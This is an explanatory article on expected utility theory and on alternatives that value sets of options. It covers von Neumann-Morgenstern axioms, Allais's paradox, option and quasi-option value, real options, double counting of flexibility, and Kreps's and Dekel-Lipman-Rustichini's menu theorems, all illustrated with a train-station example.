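# Scalar utility compared with objectives defined over sets: volume, several objectives, incomplete preferences, and the measurement of option value

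## Utility functions, menus and sets of achievable outcomes

A utility function assigns a single number to each possible outcome of a choice. Under expected utility theory, the orthodox account of rational choice under uncertainty, an agent ranks its options by the probability-weighted average of these numbers and chooses the highest. Economists and artificial intelligence researchers use the theory to model people, firms and machines, while philosophers use it as a standard for a reasonable person's preferences.

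Several proposals depart from this picture. Some score the whole set of outcomes that an agent or a person could bring about. Others keep several objectives separate, aim at a set of acceptable results, or leave some outcomes unranked. Much of the interest in sets comes from the idea that keeping a choice open has value beyond that of the best commitment available now. Economists call this extra value option value, and they dispute whether a single number can capture it. Scoring a set by its size also requires a definition of "size", and there is further dispute about who or what chooses that measure.

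### Outcomes, lotteries and preferences

An *outcome* is a description of everything that happens that matters to the decision-maker. To a traveller who doesn't care about the colour of trains, a blue train to the coast and a red one are the same outcome. A *lottery* is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* calls it a probability measure on the set of outcomes. The word covers any option with known probabilities. A sure thing is a lottery with one outcome of probability 1.

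A *preference relation* compares lotteries two at a time. A ≽ B means that the agent considers A at least as good as B. The agent strictly prefers A to B if A ≽ B but not B ≽ A, and is indifferent between them if both hold.

A ranking of outcomes alone is not enough for decisions under uncertainty. *Values*, a page of a wiki on the theory of agents, describes a choice between going left, which keeps the world as it is, and going right, which leads to something either better or worse. The order of the three outcomes does not determine which way to go. Labelling the order with arbitrary numbers does not help either, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows. The example compares an even gamble between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 with an even gamble between outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first looks better. But if the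 numbers record only the order, the top outcome could just as well be numbered 10, and then the averages are 3 and 5, so the second looks better. To compare gambles, the numbers have to represent the distances between outcomes as well as their order.

### The four axioms

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive numerical utilities from preferences between lotteries, provided those preferences satisfy four conditions.

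*Completeness* requires that for any two lotteries A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. Being indifferent between A and B satisfies the axiom, but having no view about how they compare violates it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) contrasts a person who would be equally satisfied with an apple or a banana with one who cannot compare justice and mercy. How strong the axiom is depends on what a preference is. If preferences are just dispositions to choose, completeness holds almost automatically, because a person who faces a choice ends up doing something. If they are judgments about what is better, completeness is a substantive requirement, and the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* questions whether anyone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty.

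*Transitivity* requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. The usual defence is the money-pump argument. Suppose someone holds A, finds B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, yet strictly prefers A to C. She will swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay a small sum to get A back. She now holds A again but has less money, and a trader can repeat the cycle.

*Continuity* requires that, for any three lotteries with A ≽ B ≽ C, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Many people object to this when C is death and A is ten dollars better than B, since no chance of dying, however small, seems worth taking for ten dollars. The standard reply is that the same people would accept the small risk of being killed crossing a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

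*Independence* requires that mixing the same third lottery into two others, in the same proportion, never changes their order. For any p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B exactly when "A with probability p, otherwise C" ≽ "B with probability p, otherwise C". Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to the same flip with a banana in place of the apple.

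Independence is the axiom that people most famously violate. The economist Maurice Allais devised the test in the 1950s, and a version of it uses a hundred numbered tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1, because L2 is safe, and L3 to L4, because both are risky anyway. No utility function fits both preferences. The last column is identical within each pair, so it cancels. The first preference requires 0.34 times the utility of $2,400 to exceed 0.33 times the utility of $2,500 plus 0.01 times the utility of nothing, and the second requires the reverse. Researchers still disagree about whether this counts against the people or the axiom.

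### What the theorem proves

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. For a lottery that yields outcomes x₁, x₂, … with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, that quantity is

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

The proof constructs the utility function by assigning 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. By continuity, for every outcome in between there is a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. That p is the outcome's utility. Independence then allows each prize in a lottery to be replaced with its matching gamble, which reduces the lottery to an overall chance of the best outcome. This chance equals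 the lottery's expected utility, and since the agent prefers a higher chance of the best outcome, it prefers lotteries with higher expected utility.

Suppose a holidaymaker ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok has utility 3/4. If Amsterdam has utility 1 and Cardiff has utility 5, Bangkok has utility 4, which is again three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The second scale is four times the first plus one, and both describe the same preferences. In general, replacing a utility function u with au + b, for any positive a and any b, doesn't change any choice. Utility resembles temperature in this respect. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in where they put zero and in the size of a degree, but they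 describe the same temperatures.

Because of this freedom, no outcome has an absolute utility, and it is meaningless to call one outcome "twice as good" as another. It is meaningful, however, to say that the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. Two people's utilities also lack a common scale. Both people may be indifferent between Bangkok and that same lottery, even if one would be thrilled with Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option. Anyone who wants to add or average their utilities must first decide how to align the two scales, and the axioms don't determine how to do this.

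The theorem also does not describe what goes on inside the agent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains, one can take utilities as basic and derive what to prefer from them, or take preferences as basic and treat the utility function as a summary of them.

### Policies, achievable sets and menus

The theorem does not restrict what an outcome may be. Bowling and colleagues apply it to *histories*, which are sequences of observations and actions. An agent that acts over time follows a *policy*, a rule that gives, for each history so far, the next action or the probabilities of the possible next actions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) calls a policy Markovian if it depends only on the last state visited.

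A policy and an environment together determine the probability of every history. To calculate it, multiply the chance that the environment produces each observation in the history by the chance that the policy then selects the action that follows, over all the steps. Choosing a policy therefore amounts to choosing a lottery over histories.

An agent's *achievable set* contains every outcome, or every probability distribution over outcomes, that the agent can bring about. For example, a machine might have two policies, one that succeeds with probability 0.3 and another that succeeds with probability 0.8. If it can choose between them at random with any odds, it can achieve every success probability from 0.3 to 0.8 and none outside that range.

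The reinforcement-learning researcher Roy Fox has proposed describing an agent's capabilities by such a set, without reference to rewards or utilities. According to *Utilities as Legendre duals of probabilities*, a blog post of August 2026, Fox makes three assumptions. The agent can choose any of its feasible policies. It can randomise among them, so the set is convex (it has no dents or holes). If the agent can come arbitrarily close to a distribution, it can also reach that distribution, so the set is closed (it includes its boundary). Fox calls this set the agent's capability space. It is clearer to keep that name for the whole space of possible outcomes, which contains the achievable sets of different agents, and a measure on that space can give each set a size.

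A *menu*, which economists also call an opportunity set, is a set of options from which someone will choose later. It can be a short list that someone else has drawn up, whereas an achievable set depends on what the agent can do and how the world responds. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, shows why menus matter with the example of Jill, a graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. In one society, engineering is the only career open to her. In another, she chooses it from a broad range of attractive careers. An evaluation that considers only the chosen option treats the two situations as equal.

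In the traditional economic rule, the value of a menu is the utility of its best member, which economists call *indirect utility*. Expected utility theory can still account for the value of flexibility, since waiting is worth something when useful information may arrive before the choice. But if Jill's preferences are fixed and known, the careers she would never take add nothing to the value of her menu.

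### Orders and measures

A *complete order* ranks every pair of items and allows ties. A *partial order* is transitive but may leave some pairs unranked. Mathematicians usually also require that no two different items tie in a partial order, but Foster works with "quasiorderings", which permit ties. The simplest partial order on menus is set inclusion, which ranks one menu at least as high as another if the first contains everything in the second. {apple, banana} therefore ranks above {apple}, while {apple, banana} and {cherry} are unranked, even though the first has more items.

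A *measure* gives every suitable set a size, never negative, such that the sizes of disjoint parts add up. "Suitable" is there because some wildly irregular sets cannot have a length or an area without breaking the adding-up rule. Three kinds of measure come up again and again:

- Counting gives a set the number of its members, so {apple, banana} has size 2.
- Length, area and volume suit continuous ranges. The success probabilities from 0.3 to 0.8 have length 0.5, and any finite list of points has length 0.
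- A probability measure gives the whole space size 1 and each set the chance that an item drawn at random falls inside it.

Different measures can rank the same sets differently. By length, the range from 0.3 to 0.7 is larger than the range from 0.8 to 1, but a probability measure that puts 70% of its weight between 0.8 and 1 reverses that ranking. Both satisfy the definition of a measure, so the definition does not determine which ranking to use.

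### Four departures from scalar utility

Scoring a set by its size still gives a single number and a complete order, but the order ranks menus or achievable sets instead of outcomes. The score need not depend on anyone's utilities, which is attractive when nobody knows what a person will want but risky because the world can differ in far more ways than people care about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) gives the example of a room, where people care whether it is clean but not where each particle of dust lies. The paper constructs environments in which one robot policy leaves a person with more capacity to influence the world, measured in bits, than another policy does, while putting every one of the person's goals out of reach.

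Other proposals give each option a vector, which is a list of separate scores. A country, for example, could be scored on health, education and income, the three dimensions of the United Nations' Human Development Index. A country that leads on all three ranks higher overall. If one country leads on health and another on income, the vectors alone do not rank them, and a ranking requires weighing the scores against each other. Combining the scores into one number in this way is called scalarisation.

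An agent with a target set wants the result to land within a range and has no reason to push beyond it. For example, a clinic might want its expected stock of a vaccine to be between 90 and 110 doses. An expected stock of 100 is acceptable, and 150 is no improvement. Such a goal can violate the independence axiom. Holding no doses is unacceptable and so is holding 200, but an even gamble between the two has an expectation of 100, which is acceptable. The clinic prefers 100 doses to none, yet replacing the outcome of no doses in the gamble with 100 doses raises the expectation to 150, which is unacceptable.

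The remaining departure gives up completeness. An agent may have no preference between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty, yet not be indifferent between them. If one dollar is added to either option, an indifferent agent who likes money will prefer that option, while this agent may still have no preference. Such a pair is a *preferential gap*. Separate scores can produce gaps, but an agent can also have gaps without keeping any scores. Bowling and colleagues note that Robert Aumann developed axioms without completeness in 1962. Most decision theorists, following the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, require only that it be possible to fill the gaps without breaking the other requirements of rationality.

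### Three stations

A traveller must go to one of three stations and choose a train there. Station A has one fast train to the coast. Station B has slow trains to the coast, the mountains and the city. Station C has five slow trains to the coast, leaving a minute apart. Two possible travellers have these utilities:

| Outcome | Coast-lover | Mountain-lover |
|---|---|---|
| Fast train to the coast | 10 | 3 |
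| Slow train to the coast | 9 | 2 |
| Train to the mountains | 2 | 9 |
| Train to the city | 0 | 1 |

Under the theorem, the coast-lover's 9 for the slow coast train means that she is indifferent between that train and a gamble with a 90% chance of the fast one and a 10% chance of the city, since 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

Each station is a menu of trains. Suppose the traveller is known to be the coast-lover:

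| Station | Her best train | Its utility | Number of trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fast, coast | 10 | 1 |
| B | Slow, coast | 9 | 3 |
| C | Slow, coast | 9 | 5 |

She should go to A under the best-option rule. A planner who ranks menus by the number of options they contain would send her to C. The economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu derived this counting rule from three axioms in 1990. It counts the five departures at C as five options, although to her they are all the same outcome, with a utility of 9. The planner would also send the mountain-lover to C, because the rule ignores both columns of utilities.

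## How expected utility already values keeping options open

Suppose the traveller must pick a station today, but will not know until she arrives whether she wants the coast or the mountains. The two columns of utilities now describe two tastes she may turn out to have. She puts the chance of wanting the coast at 0.6.

| Station | Best train for a coast-lover | Best train for a mountain-lover | Expected utility |
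|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fast, coast: 10 | Fast, coast: 3 | 7.2 |
| B | Slow, coast: 9 | Mountains: 9 | 9 |
| C | Slow, coast: 9 | Slow, coast: 2 | 6.2 |

Station B now has the highest expected utility, although a traveller who knew she preferred the coast would go to A. The calculation includes no value for options for their own sake, and C gains nothing from its five departures.

If she had to buy a ticket for one of B's trains today, her best choice would be the slow coast train, with an expected utility of 6.2, compared with 4.8 for the mountain train and 0.4 for the city train. B is worth 9 when she can leave the choice open, so waiting until she knows her taste adds 9 − 6.2 = 2.8. If p is the chance that she is a coast-lover, A is worth 10p + 3(1 − p), while B is worth 9 whatever p is. A is better than B only if p exceeds 6/7, or about 86%.

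### The value of flexibility

The same subtraction works for any menu. Let u_s(x) be the utility of option x under taste s. The value of flexibility is

E[max u_s(x)] − max E[u_s(x)]

where each maximum is over the options in the menu and each E is an average over tastes, weighted by their probabilities. In the first term the person learns her taste and then chooses. In the second she chooses a single option in advance and keeps it whatever her taste turns out to be.

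This difference is never negative. Under every taste, the best option in the menu is at least as good as the best commitment, which is the single option with the highest average utility. The average utility of choosing the best option under each taste is therefore at least as high as that of the best commitment. The difference is zero only when one option is best under every taste that has a positive probability. At Station B it is zero if the traveller is sure of her taste, and it peaks at 3.5 when the two tastes are equally likely.

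The proof also works if s is next year's price or the weather rather than a taste, and it does not require risk aversion. In *Increasing Value of Information Implies Separable Utility*, De Lara (2025) uses the same difference to define the value of information about an unknown state of nature.

Adding an option to a menu can't lower the first term, since nobody has to take it, but it can lower the difference. If Station B gained a train that both tastes rate at 9.5, the menu would be worth 9.5 instead of 9, but the traveller could buy that ticket today and waiting would be worth nothing. In De Lara's example, a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant who chooses both a starter and a dessert values information about the restaurant at least as much as one who chooses only a starter. A diner who may have a starter or a dessert, but not both, can't be compared in general with the one who chooses only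 a starter.

### Looking many steps ahead

The traveller reasoned backwards, from the best train under each taste to the average for each station to the best station. The Bellman equation, which the mathematician Richard Bellman introduced in the 1950s, extends this to any number of steps:

V_t(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + β Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_{t+1}(s′) ]

Here s is the agent's situation at time t, including what it knows, and a is an action. The immediate utility is r, the chance of moving to situation s′ is P, and β is a discount factor of at most 1 on later utility. The calculation starts at the last step, where the value of a situation is the utility of the best action there. The sum then includes that value in the value of every earlier action that might lead to that situation. An action that closes off good choices scores lower because the later maxima cover fewer actions.

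Suppose the traveller also chooses a hotel the night before. One is near A only, one near B only, and a third near both. At breakfast a weather forecast will move her chance of being a coast-lover to either 0.9 or 0.3, with equal probability, so tonight it is still 0.6. At 0.9, A is worth 9.3 and B is worth 9. At 0.3, A is worth 5.1 and B is still worth 9. The third hotel is worth (9.3 + 9) / 2 = 9.15, against 9 for the hotel near B and 7.2 for the one near A. Having both stations within reach is worth 0.15 to her, and she gets that figure without placing any value on the number of stations.

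### Quasi-option value

Economists worked out much of this for irreversible decisions. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher studied whether to preserve or develop a piece of land, and the French economist Claude Henry published a related analysis the same year. In the simplest version, land developed in the first of two periods stays developed, while land preserved in the first can still be developed in the second, when the benefits are known. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, replaced the uncertain future benefits with their average. That amounts to using max E where E[max] is correct, and it understates the value of preserving the land. The shortfall is the *quasi-option value*. Fisher credits the economist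 Michael Hanemann with the now-common interpretation of quasi-option value as the value of information conditional on not developing yet.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that even when quasi-option value is positive, the immediate returns to development may be large enough to justify it. They also distinguish information that arrives whether or not anyone builds from information that only building can produce. An oil company may have to drill off the California coast to find out whether there is enough oil to sell, which strengthens the case for some development. Biologists, by contrast, can research the medicinal uses of wild plants while the land stays as it is.

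Little evidence exists on how large quasi-option value is in practice. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which it justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to price benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about water quality at Clear Lake, Iowa, the cost of committing before learning more was over 75% of average willingness to pay. That figure is weak evidence about other cases because the sample was so small.

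### Real options

The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made a parallel argument about firms. A firm that can invest now or later holds something like a financial call option, which is the right to buy a share at a set price. Investing uses up the option. Pindyck (1990) notes in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that most investment spending is largely irreversible and can be delayed, so the argument applies widely.

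Fisher sets out their model of a factory that makes one widget a year forever. Say it costs $900 to build and the firm discounts the future at 10% a year. A widget sells for $100 this year, and from next year on the price will be either $150 or $50, with equal chances. In present value, the firm's plans are worth:

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Build now | $200 |
| Never build | $0 |
| Build next year whatever the price | $182 |
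| Wait, and build next year only if the price is $150 | $341 |

The usual rule in cost-benefit analysis is to go ahead if the net present value is positive. Here it is $200, so the firm would follow the rule and lose $141 by building now.

Fisher claimed that Dixit and Pindyck's option value was the same as the quasi-option value. Mensink and Requate disputed this in 2005, and Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives the exact relation. The quasi-option value is the value of waiting and learning minus the value of waiting without learning, here 341 − 182 = $159. This is the expected loss the firm avoids by not building at the low price. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the value of the best plan overall minus the value of the better of building now and never building, here 341 − 200 = $141.

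Both numbers lead to the right decision, but the firm must use them differently. It should wait if Dixit and Pindyck's value is positive. To use the quasi-option value of $159, it must first add the $182 it could get by building next year without learning anything, which Traeger calls the simple option value, and then compare the sum with the $200 from building now. If it compared only the $159 with the $200, it would wrongly build. The quasi-option value can also be positive when waiting is a mistake. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing, with equal chances. If the discount factor is below 2/3, the investor should invest at once. Dixit and Pindyck's value is then zero, but the quasi-option value is positive because learning would still be worth something to an investor who had to wait.

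### The older "option value"

A decade before Arrow and Fisher, the economist Burton Weisbrod had used the term *option value* in a different sense. He imagined a park such as Sequoia being privately owned and earning too little from visitors to cover its costs. Closing it might still be inefficient, because people who may never visit would pay to keep the option of visiting, and the owner has no way to charge them.

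Later economists turned this into a formula. The *option price* is the most a person would pay now, for certain, to keep the park available. Her *surplus* is what a visit is worth to her beyond what she pays for it, and her expected surplus is the average of this over the cases where she does and doesn't want to go. Weisbrod's option value is the option price minus the expected surplus.

Charles Cicchetti and Myrick Freeman argued in 1971 that option value is positive for anyone who dislikes risk. In 1972 Richard Schmalensee showed that it can be positive or negative. Reiling and Anderson (1980), in *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, side with Schmalensee because Cicchetti and Freeman's proof assumed without justification that two quite different outcomes give the same utility. Graham-Tomasi (1985) explains in *A Time-Sequenced Approach to the Analysis of Option Value*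 that the difficulty arises because a dollar may be worth more to a person in one case than in another.

If someone has an even chance of wanting to visit, and her surplus from a visit would be $100, her expected surplus is $50. If a dollar is worth twice as much to her in the years when she wants to go, perhaps because she can't afford to travel further in those years, she will pay up to $67 in advance, and her option value is +$17. If a dollar is worth twice as much in the other years, she will pay at most $33, and her option value is −$17.

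Whether expected surplus or option price is the right measure of the benefit depends on which markets exist. Graham-Tomasi cites Graham's 1981 work for the view that expected surplus would be appropriate if people could trade claims that pay out only in particular circumstances. Graham-Tomasi concludes that option price is the right measure without such markets.

Quasi-option value is the gain from a better plan. It requires that someone learn something before the final choice, and it is never negative. Weisbrod's option value is the difference between two monetary measures of a benefit, and it can exist even when nobody learns anything in time to act on it. A proof that quasi-option value is positive is therefore no reason to add Weisbrod's option value to the benefits of a park.

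### Counting options twice

A correctly calculated expected utility already includes the value of the options a plan leaves open, so adding a separate amount for them counts them twice. The traveller's 9 for Station B, for example, is the 6.2 from the best commitment plus the 2.8 from waiting, so it would be wrong to add another 2.8 to the 9.

The mistake can change her choice. Suppose the chance that she is a coast-lover is 0.9. Station A is worth 9.3 and B is worth 9, so she should go to A. The best commitment within B is worth 8.3, so waiting there is worth 0.7. If she adds this 0.7 to B's 9, she gets 9.7 and goes to the wrong station. Adding the bonus leads to this error whenever the chance that she is a coast-lover is between 6/7 and 13/14.

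Fisher and Hanemann make the same point about cost-benefit analysis. Quasi-option value is a correction for ignoring the prospect of learning, so an analyst who has already accounted for that prospect doesn't need it. The OECD quotes a textbook by Freeman and colleagues that calls the separate calculation "redundant" for a decision-maker who already plans optimally. A similar dispute arose earlier over Weisbrod's concept of option value. Reiling and Anderson report that in 1967 Long insisted on using option value instead of consumer's surplus, rather than adding the two, though they think he was wrong to treat them as identical when future demand is uncertain.

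### What the argument assumes

The double-counting argument applies only if the expected utility is correct, which depends partly on the probabilities. The economist Peter Bohm objected to Schmalensee's use of expected surplus, arguing that nobody knows the probabilities of each consumer's future preferences. Errors in opposite directions can also cause unequal losses. If the traveller thinks the chance is 0.9 when 0.6 would be accurate, she goes to A and loses 1.8. If she makes the opposite mistake, she goes to B and loses only 0.3. A rough preference for flexible stations might therefore serve an overconfident traveller better than her own calculation.

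Doubt about the probability doesn't by itself justify a bonus, though. If she thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3, and won't find out which before choosing a station, the average of 0.6 gives the same values as before. If she can't assign probabilities at all, the OECD observes that waiting may still help if it reveals them, but she can't calculate the expected benefit without them.

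The calculation also assumes that the list includes every taste the traveller might have. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) derives strong motives for conservation from uncertainty about future preferences, but within a standard maximisation of expected welfare. At Station B the city train adds nothing, because she would not choose it under either listed taste. If she might come to love cities and hasn't thought of this, her figure for B is too low, and adding an allowance for the missing taste would not double-count anything. The right size for that allowance is unknown, and the number of trains is a poor guide to it, because counting trains would favour C, where every train goes to the coast.

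Even with a complete list of tastes, the utilities for different tastes need a common scale, just as two people's utilities do. Doubling all the mountain-lover's utilities doesn't change her preferences, but it raises the chance at which A overtakes B from 6/7 to 12/13. Economists have tried to infer the relative weights of tastes from people's choices among menus.

Finally, the argument assigns no value to choosing for its own sake. A person who values it could describe outcomes more finely, so that taking the coast train after turning down the mountains counts as a different outcome from taking the only train available. Expected utility would then include the value of choice, and a further bonus would again count it twice. But to assign those utilities, she would have to decide how much better the coast train is when chosen from a menu of three than when it is the only option, and for that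 she needs a way to rank menus.

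## Valuing flexibility when future tastes are unknown

The calculation for the three stations used the utilities and probabilities of two tastes to rank the stations. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) started instead with a person's ranking of menus and found conditions under which she ranks them as if she were uncertain about her future tastes.

A person who knows what she will want values a menu by its best option, so combining two menus gives her one just as good as the better of the two. If she strictly prefers {coast, mountains} to {coast} and to {mountains}, she can't be ranking menus by their best option. Kreps interpreted this pattern as a sign that she is uncertain about her future tastes.

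### Kreps's theorem

Take a finite set of options and a complete, transitive ranking of all the non-empty menus that they can form. Write A ∪ B for the menu that contains everything in A and everything in B, and A ∼ B for indifference. Kreps's two axioms are:

- *Monotonicity*: if A contains everything in B, then A ≽ B. A larger menu is never worse.
- *Redundancy*: if A ∪ B ∼ A, then A ∪ B ∪ C ∼ A ∪ C for every menu C. If adding B to A brings nothing, adding B to A together with C brings nothing either.

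Redundancy is plausible for someone who will choose one option and ignore the rest. If the city train adds nothing to the coast and mountain trains, then under every taste she considers possible, one of those two is at least as good as the city, and adding a fourth train doesn't change that. The axiom fails for a planner who gives a station a bonus only when it serves all three destinations. For him, the city train adds nothing to {coast}, but adding it to {coast, mountains} earns the bonus.

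The theorem is that a ranking satisfies both axioms if and only if there is a finite list of tastes s, each with a utility function u_s, such that the person ranks menus by

V(A) = Σ max u_s(x)

where the maximum is over the options x in A and the sum is over the tastes. Lahiri (2015), in *A Teaching Note on a Theorem due to Kreps (1979)*, describes this as a sum of indirect utility functions. It is the traveller's expected utility for a station with the probabilities absorbed into the utilities.

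One can easily check that any such sum satisfies the axioms. To prove the converse, we construct the tastes from the ranking. We first fill out each menu by adding every option that would not improve it on its own. By redundancy, adding all these options at once does not improve the menu either, so the person is indifferent between the menu and its filled-out version. For each filled-out menu F, we then define a taste that gives 0 to the options in F and 1 to all others. Under that taste, a menu scores 0 if all its options are in F, and 1 if it contains any option outside F.

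If menu M scores at least as high as menu N under every such taste, then N lies inside the filled-out version of M. N therefore adds nothing to M, and by monotonicity M is at least as good as N. A similar argument shows that M is strictly better if it also scores higher under some taste.

The last step is to weight the tastes so that the totals rank all the menus correctly. The shortfall of a menu M is the total weight of the filled-out menus that contain M, and worse menus must have larger shortfalls. The weights can be assigned in order, from the best filled-out menu down to the worst. Every larger filled-out menu that contains a given filled-out menu F is strictly better than F, so it already has its weight when F's turn comes. A large enough weight on F then raises F's shortfall to any level required.

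Suppose the traveller's ranking is {coast, mountains} ≻ {coast} ≻ {mountains}. The taste built from {coast} assigns 1 to the mountains and 0 to the coast, and the taste built from {mountains} assigns the reverse. If the mountain-loving taste has weight 1 and the coast-loving taste has weight 2, the three menus are worth 3, 2 and 1 respectively.

### Different tastes behind the same ranking

Weights of 1 and 10 would give the same order, so the theorem does not determine the weights. It doesn't determine the tastes either. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, show this with a person who always prefers the longer of two menus, a ranking by counting that turns out to be a special case of Kreps's formula. Applied to three trains, their two lists of tastes are:

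| | With ties: 1 | With ties: 2 | With ties: 3 | No ties: 1 | No ties: 2 | No ties: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Mountains | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| City | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

With the tied tastes, a menu of one train is worth 4, any two trains are worth 5, and all three are worth 6. With the untied tastes, the values are 3, 5 and 6. Both lists give larger menus higher values, yet they have no taste in common, so we can't safely conclude from the ranking that the person ever expects to be indifferent between the mountains and the city.

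Even the addition in Kreps's formula has no behavioural content. Dekel and colleagues take the three tied tastes, multiply a menu's best values under two of them, and add its best value under the third. No rescaling of the total turns this rule into a sum over the same tastes, but a sum over a different list of tastes ranks menus the same way.

### Menus of lotteries

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini solved most of this problem by allowing menus to contain lotteries. Suppose a menu offers the coast train and a ticket with an even chance of the mountains or the city. Adding a ticket with an even chance of the coast or the mountains leaves the menu's value at 5 with the tied tastes, but raises it from 4.5 to 5 with the untied tastes. The increase comes from the taste that values the mountains at 2, the coast at 1 and the city at 0. Under that taste, the new ticket is worth 1.5 and each of the other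 options is worth only 1. A person who would pay to add the new ticket can't have the tied tastes.

The general proof uses the same idea. Lotteries over three outcomes fill a triangle, and under an expected-utility taste, equally good lotteries lie on parallel straight lines. Suppose two different lists of tastes represent the same ranking. We can build a menu whose boundary includes a stretch of one line for each taste on either list, then remove the boundary for a taste that appears on only one list. This adds a sliver of lotteries that are better under that taste than any already on the menu, without improving the best choice under any other taste. The sliver therefore has value under only one of the lists, so the two lists can't represent the same ranking.

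The full theorem replaces redundancy with continuity and a version of the independence axiom for menus, and also requires that the person isn't indifferent between all menus. Mixing two menus means mixing each lottery in one with each lottery in the other, in fixed proportions. Dekel and colleagues defend independence with the argument that a person who will satisfy expected utility later shouldn't mind whether she chooses before or after a coin decides which menu counts. With monotonicity as well, the value of a menu is

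V(A) = Σ μ(s) max u_s(x)

where μ(s) is a positive weight on taste s. The sum becomes an integral if there are infinitely many tastes. The list of tastes is now unique (up to a technical closure condition in the infinite case), and every representation must be additive, apart from relabelling the totals.

Because each person's list of possible future tastes is unique, the lists can be compared. If one person values an extra option whenever another does, her list includes every taste on the other's. But the result assumes that each future taste obeys expected utility. A person with one known taste that violates independence can rank menus exactly as if she were uncertain among several expected-utility tastes, so a list of several tastes is not conclusive evidence of uncertainty.

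### Likely tastes and strong tastes

These weights need not be probabilities. As Dekel and colleagues point out, one can always change them by rescaling the utilities, so the ranking can't separate the probability of a taste from the strength of its utilities. The traveller gave herself a 60% chance of being a coast-lover. Suppose instead that the chance is 20%, all the coast-lover's utilities are tripled, and all the mountain-lover's are halved. Station B is then worth 0.2 × 27 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 9, as before. Station A is still worth 7.2 and Station C 6.2, and every menu of lotteries also keeps its value.

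The difference is irrelevant to choosing a station today, but it matters to a railway company forecasting how many people will take the coast train, and to anyone who wants to know how much she would lose if the train were cancelled after she discovered she wanted it.

Dekel and colleagues sketch one solution, which is to include something she values equally under every taste. Suppose one pound is always worth one unit of utility to her. In the original version of the example, if she turns out to prefer the coast, she gets 9 from the slow coast train and 2 from the mountain train, so she would pay up to £7 extra for the coast. Adding the coast train to a menu with only the mountain train therefore has value as long as any surcharge is below £7. With no surcharge, adding it is worth 0.6 × £7 = £4.20 to her in advance. Dividing £4.20 by £7 gives the 0.6 probability that she will prefer the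 coast. The method fails if money is worth more to her under one taste than another, as it was for the park visitor who couldn't afford to travel further in some years.

Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, allows the menu to depend on a public event. His example is a retailer whose contract gives her a choice of order quantities tomorrow. The choices can depend on consumer confidence, which everyone will observe, but not on demand, which only she will know. The traveller's weather forecast can play the same role. Suppose a fine forecast makes her 90% likely to be a coast-lover and a poor one 30%, and both forecasts are equally likely. She is then indifferent between these two improvements to the ticket a coast-lover would choose:

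- after a fine forecast, an extra 1% chance of the coast instead of the mountains;
- after a poor forecast, an extra 3% chance of the coast instead of the mountains.

The coast-lover's gain from getting the coast appears on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels, however large it is. Her indifference shows that she considers this taste three times as likely after a fine forecast as after a poor one. A similar offer for mountain-lovers would show that she considers their taste seven times as likely after a poor forecast as after a fine one. The only probabilities of loving the coast that fit both ratios are 90% after a fine forecast and 30% after a poor one.

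This works only if the forecast is informative about her taste, and with more tastes she would need at least as many suitably different forecasts as tastes. The forecast must also change only the chance of each taste, not its strength. This last assumption makes the probabilities unique, but Sadowski proves that it places no restriction on choices between contracts, so those choices could never show it to be wrong.

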